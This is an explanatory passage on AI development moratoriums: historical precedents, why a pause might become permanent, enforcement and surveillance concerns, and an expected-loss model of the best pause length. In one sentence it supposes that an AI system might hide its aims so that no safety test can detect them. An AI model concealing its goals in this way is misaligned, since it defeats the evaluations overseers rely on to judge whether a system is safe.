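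Some moratoriums end when their purpose is met. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they agreed on safety rules within a year. In 2014, the United States stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous, and it resumed the funding three years later. Others last much longer than planned. Germany closed its oldest reactors in 2011 under a three-month moratorium and never reopened them. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning with no end date.

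An AI pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. If the law requires proof that a new system is safe, and no test can rule out that the system is hiding its aims, developers may never meet the condition for resuming. People could also defend the pause to protect their jobs rather than for its original purpose. Unused computing power would accumulate, so resuming would look more dangerous each year.

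Enforcement would also become more intrusive. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 180 of the same chips after five years and one after ten. That trend can't be relied on for a decade, and a pause would probably slow it. But to stop it, governments would have to control research and the exchange of ideas as well as large data centres. Critics of an indefinite pause fear that this would eventually require worldwide surveillance, and perhaps force against countries that refused to take part.

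Supporters of stopping reply that a fixed end date would restart the race even if the safety problem were unsolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of human extinction from AI, called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Its supporters can also point out that bans on cloning have lasted without a police state. But cloning offers far less profit and military power than advanced AI would.

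Much of this dispute depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk and how much a catastrophe counts. Suppose a year of pausing causes a loss of 1 and the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent. The expected loss is 10 if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50, and 1,000 if it would cause a loss of 5,000 because it also destroys the lives of future generations. Another year of pausing is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than 1.

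| Cut in the remaining risk per year of pause | Best length if a catastrophe costs 50 | Best length if it costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 years | 9 years |
| 5% | No pause | 77 years |

Making the catastrophe a hundred times worse adds only six years to the best pause if research works quickly, but if research works slowly, it changes the best choice from no pause to one that outlasts most of the people who voted for it. Bostrom gave future generations far more weight in 2003, when he calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. His conclusion assumes that value always rises in proportion to the number of people, and that a civilisation delayed for so long would be just as good. The table also holds the yearly cost at 1, although lost benefits and surveillance could raise it in later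 years.

Lawmakers could guard against an accidental permanent ban by making the pause lapse unless they vote to renew it. But if they voted on the day it was due to lapse, they would again be tempted to let it lapse, because a government with a β of 0.6 would value another period of the pause in the main example at −2.02. Holding the vote one period earlier would avoid this and still let them end a pause that had stopped being useful.
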